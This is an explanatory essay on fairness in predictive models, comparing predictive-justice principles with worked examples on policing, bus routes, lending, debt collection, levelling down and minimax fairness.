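Loi and colleagues compare two systems that send police to the same minority neighbourhoods. One predicts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city to detect crimes as they happen. In both cases, innocent residents of these neighbourhoods face more mistaken stops and searches than other people. Loi and colleagues think the predictive system is less fair, and would be even if the two had equal false positive rates. They argue that Lazar and Stone's principle can't explain the difference, because both systems operate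 in the same unjust society.

Their own test is whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. A recording of a robbery passes, but past crime locations often fail, because crime would be less concentrated in particular neighbourhoods without segregation and neglect. Some locations, such as busy stations, would still be informative because crowds attract pickpockets in any society. When evidence fails the test, they recommend more caution in using it to punish or restrict people.

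This shows that predictive justice is incomplete, but not that it is wrong. Lazar and Stone's principle gives a condition that every just model must meet, but a model that meets it can still be objectionable for another reason. The two standards can also conflict. Suppose adding a person's neighbourhood to a model would make it more accurate for poorer people, but only because of past discrimination in housing. Lazar and Stone's principle would count in favour of adding it, while Loi and colleagues would advise caution if the predictions led to punishment.

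### A transit planner

A transport agency opens a bus route wherever it forecasts at least 100 riders. Its forecasts are off by 10 riders in richer neighbourhoods and by 40 in poorer ones. In both, they are equally likely to be too high or too low. The agency considers ten neighbourhoods of each kind. In each group, five would have 120 riders and five would have 80.

In richer neighbourhoods, the errors are too small to change which routes the agency opens. It opens the five routes that would have 120 riders each, which serve 600 people in total. In poorer neighbourhoods, a route that would have 120 riders gets a forecast of 80 or 160, and one that would have 80 gets a forecast of 40 or 120. On average, the agency therefore opens half of each kind, so poorer neighbourhoods also get five routes, but these serve only 500 people.

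The accuracy gap leaves poorer neighbourhoods worse off, even though the forecasts are not consistently too high or too low and those neighbourhoods get their share of routes. People who care only about effects and people who believe in predictive justice can agree that the agency should improve its forecasts if it reasonably can.

They differ if every neighbourhood would have 300 riders. The forecasts for poorer neighbourhoods would be 260 or 340, and every route would open. Under Lazar and Stone's principle, an avoidable gap would still be wrong, but nobody would lose a bus because of it. The agency would have little reason to spend money fixing the model unless it planned to use the forecasts for something else, such as deciding how many buses to run.

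### A lender who charges for uncertainty

Suppose half of a lender's poorer borrowers have a 2% chance of default and the other half have an 18% chance. Borrowers who default repay nothing. If d is the chance of default, and the lender has no other costs, it breaks even at an interest rate of

d / (1 − d).

With full information, the lender would charge the safe borrowers about 2% and the risky ones 22%. With thin files it can't tell them apart, so it charges everyone 11%, the rate for a 10% risk.

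The predictions are calibrated, since 10% of these borrowers do default, so they satisfy Hedden's criterion. But the safe borrowers pay more than five times as much as they would with better files. The philosopher David Grant calls this kind of problem "evidentiary unfairness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, poor people who would repay their loans have trouble showing that they differ from others in their group. Going to another bank may not help, because many lenders use the same scores.

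*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that better predictions could let lenders charge low-risk families less and help more disadvantaged people buy cars. In the paper's example, however, risky borrowers would pay twice as much if the lender had better information, and the average rate would rise slightly, from 11% to 12%. More accurate predictions would therefore help some poorer people at the expense of others. A principle about how well a model works for a whole group isn't enough to judge whether that is an improvement.

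The case against the gap is stronger if the lender also charges for uncertainty. If it adds 3 percentage points for thin files, every poorer borrower pays 14%, compared with an average of 12% if the lender had full information. Poorer borrowers as a group then pay more because of the model's inaccuracy, although the risky ones still pay less than they would if the lender knew their risk.

### A debt collector who overlooks people

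A debt collector uses a model to predict which debtors could afford to pay, and sues those people. Of 100 poorer debtors, 40 could pay. The model identifies only 10 of those 40 but correctly classifies all 60 who could not pay, so its predictions are correct for 70% of poorer debtors. They are correct for 90% of richer debtors.

A perfect model would lead to 30 more lawsuits against poorer people, and none of them would ask for such a model. But Lazar and Stone's principle implies that the current model is unjust to the poor if the collector could make it more accurate for them without making it much less accurate for richer debtors.

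People who consider the inaccuracy unjust could reply that predictive justice isn't the most important consideration, so the developer may leave the model alone for the debtors' sake. They would then avoid advising the developer to fix the model at the debtors' expense, but they would still be describing the debtors as victims of an injustice that the debtors would like to continue. It is more natural to say that the inaccuracy doesn't wrong the debtors.

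A better defence is that people reuse models. If the collector sells this one to a bank, the same 30 errors lead the bank to refuse loans to 30 people who could have afforded them. A developer who doesn't know who will use a model next has a good reason to make it accurate for everyone. But this reason also depends on how the model might affect people, and it is weaker when the developer knows the model will have only one use.

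### Levelling down

Closing an accuracy gap doesn't necessarily help anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for achieving equality by making the better-served groups worse off, or by making every group worse off. The table shows how a comparison of gaps can reward this:

| | Error for richer people | Error for poorer people | Gap |
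|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Worse for richer people only | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Worse for everyone | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| Better for poorer people only | 10% | 24% | 14 points |

The last model is the only one that helps poorer people, but by the size of the gap it ranks below both levelled-down models.

Levelling down happens in practice. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 methods on seven collections of images. Most of the collections had groups defined by sex, race, age or skin type, and none had groups defined by income. One method couldn't be used on one collection, which left 90 results. In 39 of these, the method did worse than a carefully tuned ordinary model for both groups, and in 29 it did better for both. In another 9 it helped the worse-served group at the other's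 expense, and in 13 it did the reverse. The methods did this badly even though Tan and colleagues had selected the version of each that looked most likely to improve accuracy for both groups.

Equalising one kind of error can also harm people in both groups without strictly levelling down. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used American survey data to model diabetes screening, which is worthwhile for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. Screening everyone above that level misses 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and less than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Both rates become 0.7% if doctors screen white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients above 2.5%. But some white patients then have tests whose drawbacks outweigh the benefits, while some Asian patients go without tests that would have helped them.

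The usual objection to levelling down is that a change can't be an improvement if it is better for nobody. This is convincing when each person's prediction affects only that person, as in medical screening, but less so when people compete. Suppose a bank has money for only 80 loans. Eighty richer applicants have detailed files and score 0.9, while 40 equally reliable poorer applicants have thin files and score 0.6, so all the loans go to the richer applicants. If the bank knew less about the richer applicants, its predictions for them would be less accurate, but some of the poorer applicants would get loans.

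Mittelstadt and colleagues don't rule out levelling down in every case, but find that researchers rarely do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. They propose "levelling up" instead, which means requiring a minimum level of performance for every group. For example, a hospital could require a model to detect at least 90% of cancers among both richer and poorer patients. A model that detected 95% among richer patients and 91% among poorer patients would pass, so there would be no reason to lower the 95% rate to close the gap.

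### Equal, minimax or best for everyone

Developers who want to do better for poorer people can aim for equal accuracy, for the highest possible accuracy for the worst-served group, or for the highest possible accuracy for every group. Suppose the ordinary model has an error of 30% for poorer people and 10% for richer people. No available model has an error below 24% for poorer people, and any model that reaches 24% has an error of at least 20% for richer people.

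| Aim | Error for richer people | Error for poorer people |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | 10% | 30% |
| Equal accuracy | 24% | 24% |
| Best accuracy for the worst-served group | 20% | 24% |
| Best accuracy for every group | 10% | 24% |

Computer scientists call the third aim minimax fairness, because it minimises the maximum error of any group. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) explain in *Minimax Group Fairness* why it is never worse for any group than equal accuracy. If a model has the same error for every group, the minimax model's highest error by definition can't be above that level, so no group's error can be. Equal accuracy can therefore differ from minimax only by adding errors that help no one, such as the 4 points for richer people in the table.

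Diana and colleagues find the minimax model by repeated reweighting. Each group starts with a weight equal to its share of the data. The developers train a model, multiply each group's weight by

e^(η × group's error),

and train again, where η controls the size of the steps. With η = 1, a group with an error of 0.30 has its weight multiplied by 1.35, and one with an error of 0.10 by 1.11. The worse-served group gradually gains influence. The final model chooses at random among the versions from all the rounds.

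They tested this on the COMPAS data, with groups defined by race and sex. The minimax model's error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. A method designed to equalise errors had rates of 38% to 39% for all groups, higher than the minimax model's rate for any group. These errors were measured on the data used to build the models, so they show how well the methods can fit data, but not how well the models would predict new cases.

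Minimax fairness also has drawbacks. Under it, a tiny gain in accuracy for poorer people can justify a large loss for richer people, as long as poorer people still have the higher error. It also helps whichever group has the highest error, even if that group is rich, whereas Lazar and Stone give priority to disadvantaged groups. And once the highest group error is as low as possible, minimax fairness gives no guidance about the other groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) addresses this by next minimising the second-highest error, then the third-highest, and so on.

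The fourth aim avoids the trade-off by giving each group the predictions that work best for it. In the table, developers would use the ordinary model for richer people and the minimax model for poorer people. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) has a similar aim and trains a separate final stage of the model for each group. This approach requires knowing each person's group when making a prediction, whereas the minimax method requires it only during training. The law may forbid using that information to make predictions in areas such as credit.

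Improving accuracy for every group can leave a gap or widen it. The most successful method in Tan and colleagues' comparison was RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images and was not designed to reduce bias. They classified its results as better for both groups on all seven collections, but the accuracy gap grew on five of them, by less than a percentage point each time. Someone who insisted on equal accuracy would have to count those five results as changes for the worse.

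Some researchers turn this aim into a rule that no group may have a higher error than it would with ordinary training. The rule prevents levelling down, but it also protects any advantage richer people start with. It would forbid change A in the city example, which reduces poorer residents' error by 10 points and raises richer residents' error by 1. Lazar and Stone's principle would allow that change and is the better standard in this respect. Developers should look first for improvements that make nobody worse off. When no such improvements remain, a small loss for people the model already predicts well can be fair if it brings a large gain for people it predicts less well.
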